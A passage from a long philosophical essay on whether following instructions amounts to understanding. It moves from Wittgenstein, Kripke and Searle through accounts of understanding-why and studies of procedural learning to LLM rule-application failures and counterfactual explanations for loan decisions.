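In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher training a pupil to write out number series. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and passes every test up to 1000. When asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil says he continued in the same way. He seems to have understood the order as most people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on."

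Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both rules, so it can't show which one he was following. Adding the instruction "Always add the same amount" wouldn't necessarily help, because he might have his own idea of what counts as the same.

Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

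x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit quus as well as plus, so they don't settle whether the right answer is 125 or 5. She might say that she had always meant to count out both heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that a disposition settles what she *will* say but not what she *should* say. He concluded, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about her, taken in isolation, makes it true that she means plus. Other people take her to mean plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough.

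Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and some deny that Wittgenstein drew it. John McDowell pointed to Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation of it, and which people show in how they act from case to case. But the puzzle exposes a gap in Fodor's account, on which someone follows a rule if a representation of it helps to cause her behaviour. The sceptic will ask what makes it a representation of that rule rather than one that differs only in cases nobody has reached yet.

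Understanding what a rule requires is different from understanding why it works. A pupil told to keep adding two who writes 1002, 1004, 1006 understands the order in the sense that he knows what it requires. Nobody has given him a purpose for the series, so he can't yet ask whether adding two is a good way to achieve it. Nadia likewise understands what her card requires, which is all she needs to follow it.

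### The man with the rulebook

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that following instructions is not enough for understanding. He published it in 1980 in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He had in mind programs such as Roger Schank's, which answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers said that these programs literally understood the stories.

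Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out others as the rules direct, and passes these back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that they are answers, or that there was a story. He later put the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

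1. A computer program is purely formal. It operates on symbols by their shape (syntax), whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about hamburgers, debts and so on (semantics).
3. Operating on symbols by their shape isn't enough by itself to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program isn't enough by itself for having a mind.

The room is there to support premise 3. Searle has everything a computer gets from its program, and he still doesn't understand a word.

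According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and slips of paper may understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Jack Copeland objected that the system might still understand it, because a part of someone may be able to do what the person can't, much as a person's visual system judges distances by methods she couldn't describe or use. This seems logically right, but it shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out a system inside him that understands Chinese, and anyone who thinks there is one still needs a reason to believe it.

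The *robot reply* is that the symbols in the room lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If we put the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, it could link the character for "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle said this concedes his main point, since it adds causal connections with the world to the program. He also thought the addition wouldn't help. Some slips might now come from a camera, and some he hands out might move the robot's arms, but they would all still be meaningless shapes to him. A defender of the robot reply can accept the concession, because it is a serious problem only for someone who held that the right program is enough for understanding, whatever it is connected to.

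Searle's argument concerns understanding a language. In his 2017 book *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, the philosopher Kareem Khalifa distinguishes this from understanding why something is so and from understanding how to do something, such as play the trumpet. The man in the room understands his instructions, which are in English, but he doesn't understand Chinese or why the rulebook produces good answers. These are different shortcomings, because someone could explain to him how the rules pair questions with parts of a story without telling him what any Chinese character means. Fluent speakers of Chinese, in turn, seldom know why the rules of their grammar work as they do.

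So even if Searle is right, learning instructions might still lead someone to understand why a procedure works. If he is wrong, and the system does understand Chinese, it might still not understand why its rulebook works.

### Hills's six abilities

To see what Nadia lacks, we need an account of what it takes to understand why something happens. Sullivan adapts a standard case. A man comes home to find his house on fire, and the fire marshal tells him that old 9-volt batteries sparked in their cardboard box. He knows how these batteries behave and sees that taping their ends would have prevented the fire. He tells his young daughter that the house burned down "because old batteries caught fire". She believes him and now knows the cause, but most philosophers would say that she understands little or nothing about why the house burned down.

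Alison Hills argued in "Understanding Why" (2016) that someone like the daughter lacks a set of abilities. On her view, someone who understands why the house burned down correctly believes that the batteries were the reason, and can also, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow somebody else's explanation of the fire;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about the batteries that there would be, or probably would be, a fire;
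4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as loose batteries in a pile of newspapers;
5. give the right explanation when told only about the fire;
6. give the right explanation of a similar fire.

Hills called these abilities a kind of know-how. She thought someone could read in a book that Tibbles is a mammal because Tibbles is a cat, and so know it, without being able to make such connections on their own.

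Sullivan accepts the six abilities but denies that they are know-how. Nobody can be sure of learning to shape a vase on a potter's wheel from videos, partly because a potter has to learn how the clay feels. A detective who can tell honest witnesses from liars has a different sort of ability, which leads to true beliefs rather than to a physical product. Sullivan thinks the six abilities are like the detective's. Following and giving explanations mostly takes a command of language, and even the daughter can answer some questions about the fire. Drawing a conclusion takes judgement.

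Sullivan argues that the ability to handle similar cases comes with ordinary knowledge. On her view, people don't know something if they would have got it wrong had things been slightly different. So someone who knows that the 9-volt batteries caused the fire would also have been right if the box had held AA batteries, which would not have started a fire.

That last step is the weakest. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, replies that Sullivan confuses the abilities someone uses to get knowledge with those she gains when she understands. In his example, Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar (it has a positive and a negative end) because it is shaped like a pyramid with a triangular base. She uses good judgement in trusting the book, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. But when she learns that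 a water molecule is bent, she may not realise that it must be polar too, because judging textbooks well doesn't enable her to work out a molecule's polarity from its shape.

Morita's example shows that Alice can know the cause without having Hills's fourth ability. But it doesn't show that this ability is know-how, and Morita allows that the ability Alice lacks may be the same kind as the detective's. So even if Sullivan is right that understanding why is not like throwing pots, he can still be wrong that knowing the cause is enough for it.

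### Khalifa's longer list of explanations

Khalifa doesn't think that understanding requires any special ability. Kelp calls philosophers on Khalifa's side of the dispute "explanationists", because they hold that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it, and calls their opponents "manipulationists". In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa suggests, as a first approximation, that someone understands why p if and only if, for some q, she knows that q explains p.

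The obvious objection is that rote learning isn't understanding. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Newman (2012) says that a beginner who memorises the law of refraction, some starting conditions and a consequence no more understands that consequence than someone who has memorised one grandmaster's game understands how to win at chess. In a later paper, he describes a person who has learned by rote that a plane can fly because the air pressure above its wings differs from the pressure below. Asked how a hang-glider stays up, she just stares. Newman thinks she lacks know-how that more facts wouldn't supply.

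Khalifa replies that she does lack facts. Someone who can deal with the hang-glider knows explanations of both its flight and the plane's, and may also know in more detail how the pressure and the lift are connected. He considers this a difference of degree, since a person who can explain more understands more. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa says that students who learn an explanation by rote have some understanding, though they could have more.

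Khalifa's 2017 book sets a very low minimum for understanding, which is believing an explanation that is approximately true. Someone understands better as she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, or as her grasp of them comes to resemble scientific knowledge more closely. How much she needs depends on the situation. Khalifa says his understanding of why his car moves consists of little more than being able to press the gas pedal. That is enough for driving around Vermont, but it would not impress a mechanic.

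De Regt and Höhl, in a review also titled *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that believing an explanation brings even the modest abilities Khalifa thinks it does. Khalifa holds that having the concept of an explanation requires being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. De Regt and Höhl describe a student who believes her professor's account of an electric circuit but has no idea what would happen if a resistor replaced one of its LEDs.

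Morita distinguishes between what follows from the meaning of "cause" and what doesn't. Anyone who knows what "cause" means can say that, other things being equal, the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. So the student can say what would happen without whatever her professor cited. But to answer the question about the resistor, she needs to know more about circuits or be able to work it out, and she can't get either from the word "cause".

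Khalifa can add the fact about the resistor to what a better-informed student knows, but he can do the same for any question she turns out to be able to answer, including questions nobody has asked her yet. If she works out the answer on the spot, it seems more natural to say that she came to know it *because* she understood the circuit.

### A van, a mattress and a borrower

These theories suggest a practical test for understanding a procedure. Someone who understands why a procedure works can repair it when a step fails, adapt it to a new goal, and say when not to use it. Nadia's card has an example of each.

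At two in the morning, the middle of the recording, a van hides the spot where the bicycle was left. Step 2 tells her what to do if the bicycle is there and what to do if it is gone, but she can't see which. Her supervisor would go to the nearest frame with a clear view, because using the exact middle matters only for keeping the number of looks down. If the bicycle was there before the van came and gone after the van left, he would also know that the theft happened behind the van and that the recording can't narrow down the time further.

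The next week, somebody dumps a mattress in the yard, and Nadia has to find out when. If she only replaces "bicycle" with "mattress" on the card, she will discard the wrong half every time, because the mattress is missing at first and there later. She also needs to swap the two halves of step 2. Someone who sees why can use the method on quite different problems, such as finding the first of a thousand daily backups to contain a damaged file. Ten checks are enough for that if the damage stays once it appears.

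The third case is the most revealing because no step fails. A neighbour borrowed the bicycle at one o'clock and brought it back at three, and a thief took it at five. Nadia looks at two o'clock, sees that the bicycle is gone, and discards everything after that. By following the card, she identifies the neighbour instead of the thief. Her supervisor would have first asked whether anyone could have brought the bicycle back.

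A person who doesn't notice that she has reached the limits of her knowledge has no reason to ask. Ylikoski (2019), in another review titled *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, criticises Khalifa for paying too little attention to people's *sense* of understanding, which they use to judge when they know enough and when they need to learn more. That sense can be badly wrong, as Nadia's would be if she concluded from fifteen successful steps that she had the thief.

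The test shouldn't require anyone to carry out the repair. Sullivan points out that someone can understand why a potter must centre the clay without being able to make a vase, and Newman argues that someone can understand why planes stay up without being able to calculate the forces on one. It is enough that Nadia can say what should change and why. Someone can also pass the test without understanding the method. A guard who has worked there for twenty years may have learned from experience what to do about vans, so we have to test him with a problem he hasn't met before.

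### Would a longer card do?

The supervisor could add three lines to the card: "If something blocks the view, use the nearest clear frame. If you are looking for something that appeared, swap the two halves of step 2. If anyone might have brought the thing back, watch the whole recording instead." Nadia would then handle the van, the mattress and the borrower as well as he does.

Critics of the instruction claim will say that he could add these lines only because he already knew what might go wrong. But a defender can offer something better than a longer list of special cases:

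*Use this method when the thing is there throughout one part of the recording and missing throughout the rest. Look at any clear frame, decide which part it belongs to, and keep the side where the change must be.*

This covers all three problems and many more. Unlike the baker told to do whatever lets the acid build up, Nadia can follow her instruction, because she knows what it is for a bicycle to leave and stay away. For a procedure this simple, instructions can evidently contain everything an explanation would have told her.

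One could object that the new card works only because the explanation is hidden in it, as the condition for using the method. A defender can accept this, since the instruction claim allows it, but the claim then succeeds here because the card includes the reason rather than making it unnecessary.

A more serious difficulty is that Nadia still has to apply the new instruction. When she turns to the backups, she has to judge whether a damaged file could ever repair itself. A further instruction might tell her how to judge that, but she would have to apply it too, and Carroll's Tortoise showed that this leads to an infinite regress. Explanations have the same limitation. If her supervisor had told her that the method works because a stolen bicycle doesn't come back, she could have memorised that sentence without being able to use it, as Newman's beginner did with the law of refraction.

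In principle, the list could be long enough to leave nothing to Nadia's judgement. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. It would pass any conversation test within that length, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence. Even Nadia's list would be enormous. If each of fifteen looks can show the bicycle, its absence or a blocked view, there are 3¹⁵ possible sequences of results, or about 14 million, for a single recording and a single goal. With a complete list she would pass the test of repair, adaptation and limits, but only because somebody else had anticipated every question.

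A list of instructions helps Nadia only in the cases its writer foresaw, unless she can extend it. The best evidence that she understands the method would therefore be that she could write the next line of the card herself. Hills would say she can do this because she has certain abilities, and Khalifa because she knows more explanations. On either view, she might well have gained this understanding by reading instructions, though perhaps less easily than by being told the reason. Experimenters can test whether it is less easy.

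## Experiments that separate following steps from knowing why they work

A simple test is to teach two groups the same procedures and tell only one of them how the machine works. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, did this with a control panel that had a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The operator had to make one of the lights flash.

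### The phaser bank

Twenty people first learned a story borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired the phasers of the starship Enterprise. Power flowed from the ship into an energy booster, then into a main and a secondary accumulator. The knob connected one accumulator to the phasers, and a button released its energy, which made the light flash. The learners had to answer every question in a quiz on the story before they could go on, and a diagram of the system hung on the wall while they trained. Another twenty people did not learn the story. Both groups then had identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for when some part had failed.

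People who knew the story took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, against 270 for people who learned only the steps. The difference was statistically clear for only three of the ten procedures: the first one and the two that introduced switching to the other accumulator when one had failed. Learning the story took 1,141 seconds and saved about 760 seconds over the whole set, so training took about 380 seconds longer with the story than without it.

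The case for the story rests on what people did with the procedures afterwards. These are results from a test a week later:

| | Steps only | Steps and story |
|---|---|---|
| Fired normally with the main accumulator | 95% | 99% |
| Switched to the main accumulator when the secondary had failed | 63% | 100% |
| Took a short cut where there was one | 16% | 48% |
| Gave up at the right point when only the phasers had failed | 21% | 11% |
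| Correct over all trials | 71% | 78% |

Kieras and Bovair created the short cuts by deliberately putting unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. If the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, the booster is broken and nothing further will work, but the training told people to turn the knob and press the button before reporting a fault. Someone who knows what the light means can skip those steps. When the experimenters asked for short cuts straight after training, accuracy fell from 70% to 60% among people who had learned only the steps and stayed just above 80% among people who knew the story.

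The phaser failure suggests that people don't always apply the reasons they know. If the main accumulator's light is on and the phasers still don't fire, the fault must be in the phasers, so there is no point in trying the other accumulator. People could work this out from the story, yet over the three tests about 80% of those who knew it tried the other accumulator anyway. Kieras and Bovair think that both groups had simplified the malfunction procedures to a rule of always trying both accumulators.

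The story also made people more likely to decide, wrongly, that the panel couldn't work, and so never press the button. This mistake accounted for 28% of the 174 errors made by people who knew the story (about 49) but only 5% of the other group's 300 (about 15).

In a second experiment, ten new people had to discover the procedures for themselves. The five who knew the story fired the phasers after an average of 7.4 actions, when seven was the minimum. Four of the five who didn't know it found the easier procedure first, and they took an average of 26 actions, when five was the minimum. But by their last run through the malfunctions, the two groups needed about the same number of actions. The samples were tiny, and the experimenters had told the group without the story that they expected trial and error, which may have discouraged that group from thinking.

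A laboratory computer read the switches and turned on the lights, and there were no phasers. The story was false about what was behind the panel, but it correctly implied how the lights would respond to each setting of the controls, which was all the operators needed. A technician sent to repair the computer would have learned nothing useful from it.

### Which reasons are worth learning

Kieras and Bovair pointed out that nearly everyone can use a telephone, though hardly anyone knows how the network works. They predicted that knowledge of a device, however shallow, would help only if the user could infer what to do from it. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that people were helped by information that let them infer the exact steps, and that the device's overall function and the principles behind it were unimportant. He wrote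 a program that used the amount of inference each control action required to predict how long people would pause before it, and the measured pauses supported the predictions.

The reasons helped because the learners turned them back into instructions, which a defender of the instruction claim might welcome. But the learners produced those instructions themselves, when they needed them, and some were shortcuts that the training had not taught.

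The reasons in the phaser story were causes, but someone who asks why she should do a step may want to know its purpose. Smith and Goodman (1984) compared these kinds of reasons in instructions for assembling an electrical circuit. One version gave the steps with little explanation, another added the purpose of the steps, and a third mixed purposes with an account of how the circuit worked. The plain steps took longest to read and led to the most errors. The version with purposes alone led to the best recall and the best performance on a similar circuit, with the mixed version close behind. This suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing what each step was for, though the gap is too small to show that knowing how a circuit works is useless.

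Konoske and Ellis (1986) ran similar experiments with a model crane. Explaining the purpose of the steps helped people build it, both at first and a month later. But the explanations gave no advantage in one experiment where the builders were US Navy personnel with mechanical experience, presumably because they could see for themselves why each step was there.

### A faster wheel

People have improved many useful things in small steps over a long time without being able to explain why they worked. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment that recreated this process in a laboratory. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next student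 in a chain of five.

Fourteen chains did only this. The average speed on a student's last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth, with a maximum of around 154. The students then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, both better than chance. The later students built much better wheels but understood no more than the earlier students.

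The wheel's speed depends on two factors. Weights close to the hub make it easier to set spinning, and weights placed off-centre can give it a better start. In another fourteen chains, students could also hand on a written theory, but their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both factors, and 18 received one that mentioned neither. Those who inherited a theory about one factor did better on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. Even a correct theory about one factor probably kept students from learning about the other by narrowing the range of wheels they tried. Students without a theory who happened to build only one type of wheel showed the same lopsided results.

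Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the experiment, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of causes is different from no understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. The experimenters accept that intelligence plays some part.

The setting also made it easier to succeed without a theory. A run took about half a minute and ended with an exact score, so students could keep whatever worked. Nobody changed the track or asked for the slowest wheel. Copying a good design would have helped much less if a student had only one try at designing a wheel for a different job.

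### Directions to a hidden treasure

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues studied instructions that people write for each other. They ran four preregistered experiments. All four used 24 maps of a dungeon with a hidden treasure, arranged in 12 pairs that differed only in small details.

In the first experiment, 50 people who could see a whole map wrote messages to help a partner, who would see only the area immediately around her, find the treasure. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words. They were longer for maps with many corridors and dead ends than for open maps, but the distance to the treasure made no difference. The writers seem to have written more where a wrong turn would do more harm, as a speaker in Harding and colleagues' model would.

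The researchers then needed to score the messages. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each one into a *policy*, which recommends moves in particular places, and a *value map*, which marks how promising each place is. "Go up twice" contributes to the policy, and "the top-left corner" contributes to the value map. A simulated traveller, who also saw only its surroundings, used both to search for the treasure. When the guidance was unusable or kept leading to dead ends, the traveller asked for a new translation. The score, or utility, of message e on map w was

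U(e, w) = −α × REPLAN(e, w) − β × LEN(e, w) + γ × SUCC(e, w).

REPLAN is the average number of new translations per attempt, LEN is the number of steps in the shortest successful attempt, and SUCC is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. The weights α, β and γ are zero or more. If every attempt fails, LEN is the maximum number of steps allowed. Suppose the traveller makes ten attempts with a message, succeeds in eight, takes 20 steps in the shortest successful one and asks for five new translations in all. The message then scores −0.5α − 20β + 0.8γ. LEN counts only the best attempt, so a vague message can do well on it by luck, and the other two terms have to penalise the vagueness.

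For each map, the researchers used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message. Fifty people rated how helpful the messages were, another 50 searched for the treasure with no message, and 150 searched with one message per map. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings rose by about 18 points from bad to medium and again from medium to good. Any message shortened the path by nearly eight steps on average, and each increase in quality shortened it by another three or four. The improvement varied a lot from map to map.

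Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the translation into a policy and a value map was necessary by having the language model read the message and choose the traveller's next move directly. They then tried to predict people's ratings from three scores at once: the utility above, the direct-action score, and a score that favoured short messages. Moving from the lowest to the highest utility on a map was associated with a rise of about 38 points in the rating. The same change in the direct-action score was associated with a rise of 0.08 points, and in the brevity score with 0.85, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

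The direct-action score did much worse, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers had chosen the messages to differ in utility, not in the direct-action score. The direct-action version also had no penalty for replanning, and when the researchers removed terms from the utility formula one at a time, replanning and success mattered most. So the policy and value map may explain only part of the utility score's advantage. The comparison was also based on ratings, so it doesn't show which score would better predict how far people walked.

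The good messages guided travellers by landmarks, as one map illustrates. The bad message for that map was "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." The medium one counted key presses (left three times, up three times, right three times, and so on). If a traveller miscounts one press, she starts every later instruction from the wrong square and can't tell from the message that she has made a mistake. The good message began "Go left until you hit a wood box" and continued from landmark to landmark, so she can check where she is at each turn.

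The simulated traveller had this trouble with counted moves, which made up most of the messages on the hardest map, often in long strings. It reached the treasure there in under 5% of attempts. Step counts appeared in 60% of the 15 cases where people rated a message highly but the simulation often failed with it, compared with 16% of the 19 cases where the simulation did well but people did not rate the message highly. These experiments don't establish whether people also get lost when they follow counts, because no group received the same route in both forms.

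Messages that described only where the treasure was had an average rating of 25, compared with 62 for those that gave only moves and 64 for those that gave both. Across all maps, the small advantage of giving both could be due to chance, but it grew as the maps got harder. Knowing the destination probably helps a lost traveller in the same way that knowing the purpose of a step helps someone assembling a circuit, because the traveller can work out another route.

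All of this concerns explanations of how to do something. Nobody asked why the treasure was in that corner or why one route was better than another, and every traveller had one task, which the writer knew in advance. To test whether reasons help with a task the writer hadn't foreseen, as they helped Maya the day after her power cut, the researchers would have to move the treasure after the message was written.

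### Models that state a rule and misapply it

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows his rulebook perfectly, but two papers from June 2025 report language models that seemed to have a rule and failed to carry it out.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and equally often at editing one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when deciding whether a given example fitted the concept (an error score of 0.55, where guessing scores 1). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly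 identified the word as not rhyming.

The paper's title refers to the fake villages of Russian legend, which were all façade, and its argument turns on why exams work for people. An *interpretation* f of a concept sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and f\* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch her. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a *keystone* if it is as small as possible and

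for every interpretation f that a person might have, if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. In that case, we can't interpret its exam results as we would a person's.

The weak point is using a definition as the keystone, since many students could define a Shakespearean sonnet and then botch the metre. Mancoridis and colleagues see this problem. They tried counting a concept as understood only if the model had also classified several examples correctly, but its later answers improved only modestly. They respond to the worry that people might fail the tasks too by giving examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. This is plausible for the rhyme example, but without people's scores on the same questions, it is hard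 to say how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to machines.

Models also judged their own examples in a separate query. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.03. But reasoning at length did not help in every test. When models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers, o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46.

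In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure works for any number of disks: the solver moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, then moves the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. But carrying out the procedure takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, the fewest possible, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

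Models that reasoned at length did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both failed completely, and near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well under their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. If that is right, the models failed for some reason other than being unable to find the steps.

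*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes this interpretation. One of its two authors credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, but readers can check the main objections themselves. Some of the puzzles were impossible. In a river-crossing puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs of people. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs can't all cross in such a boat, so a model that fails to find a solution for them has not made a mistake.

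The comment also argues that the researchers mistook a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. Fifteen disks need at least 32,767 moves, so the limit of about 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would leave about two tokens for each move. A model that gives up there may still know the method. The limit is a much weaker explanation for failure at ten disks, which need at least 1,023 moves. The comment suggests accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves. This would show whether a model has the procedure, but not whether it can carry out a thousand steps without losing its place, which may be what matters to a user who gives it a long procedure.

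The models in both papers date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have appeared since, so the scores can't establish what current models do. Neither paper tested whether a model knew *why* a rule works.

### When the reasons were worth having

For people, knowing the steps was enough when the task stayed the same. A week after training, nearly everyone could still fire the phasers normally, whether or not they knew the story. Students could improve a wheel by copying and adjusting because they soon found out whether a change had worked. Knowing why the steps worked helped people discover a procedure nobody had taught them, shorten a wasteful one, switch to a backup, and assemble a circuit similar to one they had built before.

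This supports two parts of the test that Nadia's supervisor passed, repairing a procedure and adapting it. It gives much less support to the remaining part, knowing when a procedure no longer applies. People who knew the phaser story usually kept trying after the phasers had failed, and sometimes gave up on a panel that worked. Knowing the reasons for a procedure may make people more willing to draw conclusions about a device, including some that are wrong.

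Defenders of the instruction claim also have a good reply to these experiments. Kieras and Bovair compared an explanation with deliberately inefficient instructions. They could have given a third group a few instructions such as "If the booster light is off, report a fault at once." That group might have matched the people who had the explanation on every malfunction in the experiment. A fair comparison would test both groups on a malfunction that the writer of the instructions hadn't thought of.

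## When the explanation of a decision is meant to tell its subject what to change

The operators of the phaser panel could turn a knob and see at once which light came on. When a computer program rejects a loan application, the applicant usually can't experiment like that. She may have to save for a year before it is worth applying again, so she wants to know beforehand what to change.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people in her position a *counterfactual explanation*, so called because it describes a situation that didn't occur. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it turned her down because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if it had been £45,000.

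### The smallest change

Such explanations have a general form. A program gave a certain score because some of the person's data had certain values. If those values had been different in a stated way, and everything else had stayed the same, the program would have given a different score. Many statements of this form are true of any refusal, and the ideal one changes as little as possible. Let x₀ be the applicant's actual data and h(x) the program's decision on data x. We then look for the x that

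minimises dist(x, x₀), subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀),

where dist measures how far apart two sets of data are. Someone has to choose that measure, and Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open. They also think that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require the lender to reveal how the program works inside, or the applicant to understand it, which could involve millions of variables. It describes only how the decision depended on her data, and that dependence may be foolish. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. The explanation that he wouldn't have trusted her if she had been born under another sign would be true, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

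They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result from the current program. They also suggested judging an explanation by the action it is meant to support, which is close to the task claim. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) reports that organisations want to use counterfactual explanations because people find them easy to understand and because they comply with European data protection law.

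### A pay rise or a bigger balance

An explanation meant to tell someone what to change can be true and still be poor advice. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows this with a loan example. *Recourse* here means the actions someone can take to get an unfavourable decision reversed. A lender's program adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Suppose an applicant called Elena earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank.

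| | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Raise the salary alone | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the balance alone | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the salary and save 30% of the rise | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A counterfactual method would typically suggest raising either the salary or the balance while leaving the other unchanged. The last row also uses the fact that, in this example, people saving for a home put aside 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar Elena earns therefore adds $1 to her total directly and another 5 × $0.30 = $1.50 through her balance. She is $25,000 short, so she needs to earn $25,000 ÷ 2.5 = $10,000 more.

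If she aimed for $100,000 and went on saving as before, her balance would reach $32,500 and her total $262,500. She would get the loan, but only after a pay rise two and a half times as big as she needed. The explanation correctly described what the program's output would have been if someone had entered a higher salary in her application and left the balance unchanged. But Elena has to change her actual salary, which also affects her savings.

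Karimi and colleagues therefore search for actions instead of altered data. To predict what a pay rise would do for Elena, they take three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to her. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of her balance must come from something besides her salary.
2. Set her salary to $85,000 and leave the rule about saving in place.
3. Calculate everything that follows. Her new balance is 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

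They then look for the set of actions A that

minimises cost(A; x₀), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x₀),

where x_A is the data she would have after A and all its effects. Measuring each change against the range of that quantity in their simulated data, they find that the extra $5,000 in the bank costs Elena about twice as much effort as the $10,000 pay rise.

That result is hard to take literally. Someone who puts aside 30% of a $75,000 salary and leaves it in the account saves $5,000 in under three months, so Elena could wait. The equation leaves out this option because it makes her balance depend on her salary and not on how long she has been saving. Such a recommendation is only as good as the causal model behind it, and a lender might know much less about an applicant's savings than the applicant does.

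Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known. But advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation also makes a causal assumption, that the things a person changes have no effect on the rest of her data. When that assumption is false, the advice can waste effort or fail altogether. Suppose a program predicts the yield of a rice paddy, and a counterfactual explanation suggests that a higher site would do better, all else being equal. The air might cool by about 1°C for every 100 metres the farmers climb, and the colder paddy may do no better than the old one.

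*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a proof that nobody can guarantee a recommendation will succeed without knowing the full causal model. It also describes a method that uses a diagram of what affects what, without the exact equations, to find recommendations with a high probability of success.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. For one man of 32 whom the program rated a risk, the nearest counterfactual was the same man six years older. Their method recommended that he wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. For 50 such applicants, the recommendations from earlier methods required 39% more effort on average when the program was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These results are all calculations, and the same fitted equations produced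 the recommendations and predicted their success. To test whether the advice works, researchers would have to see what applicants did with it and whether they later got credit.

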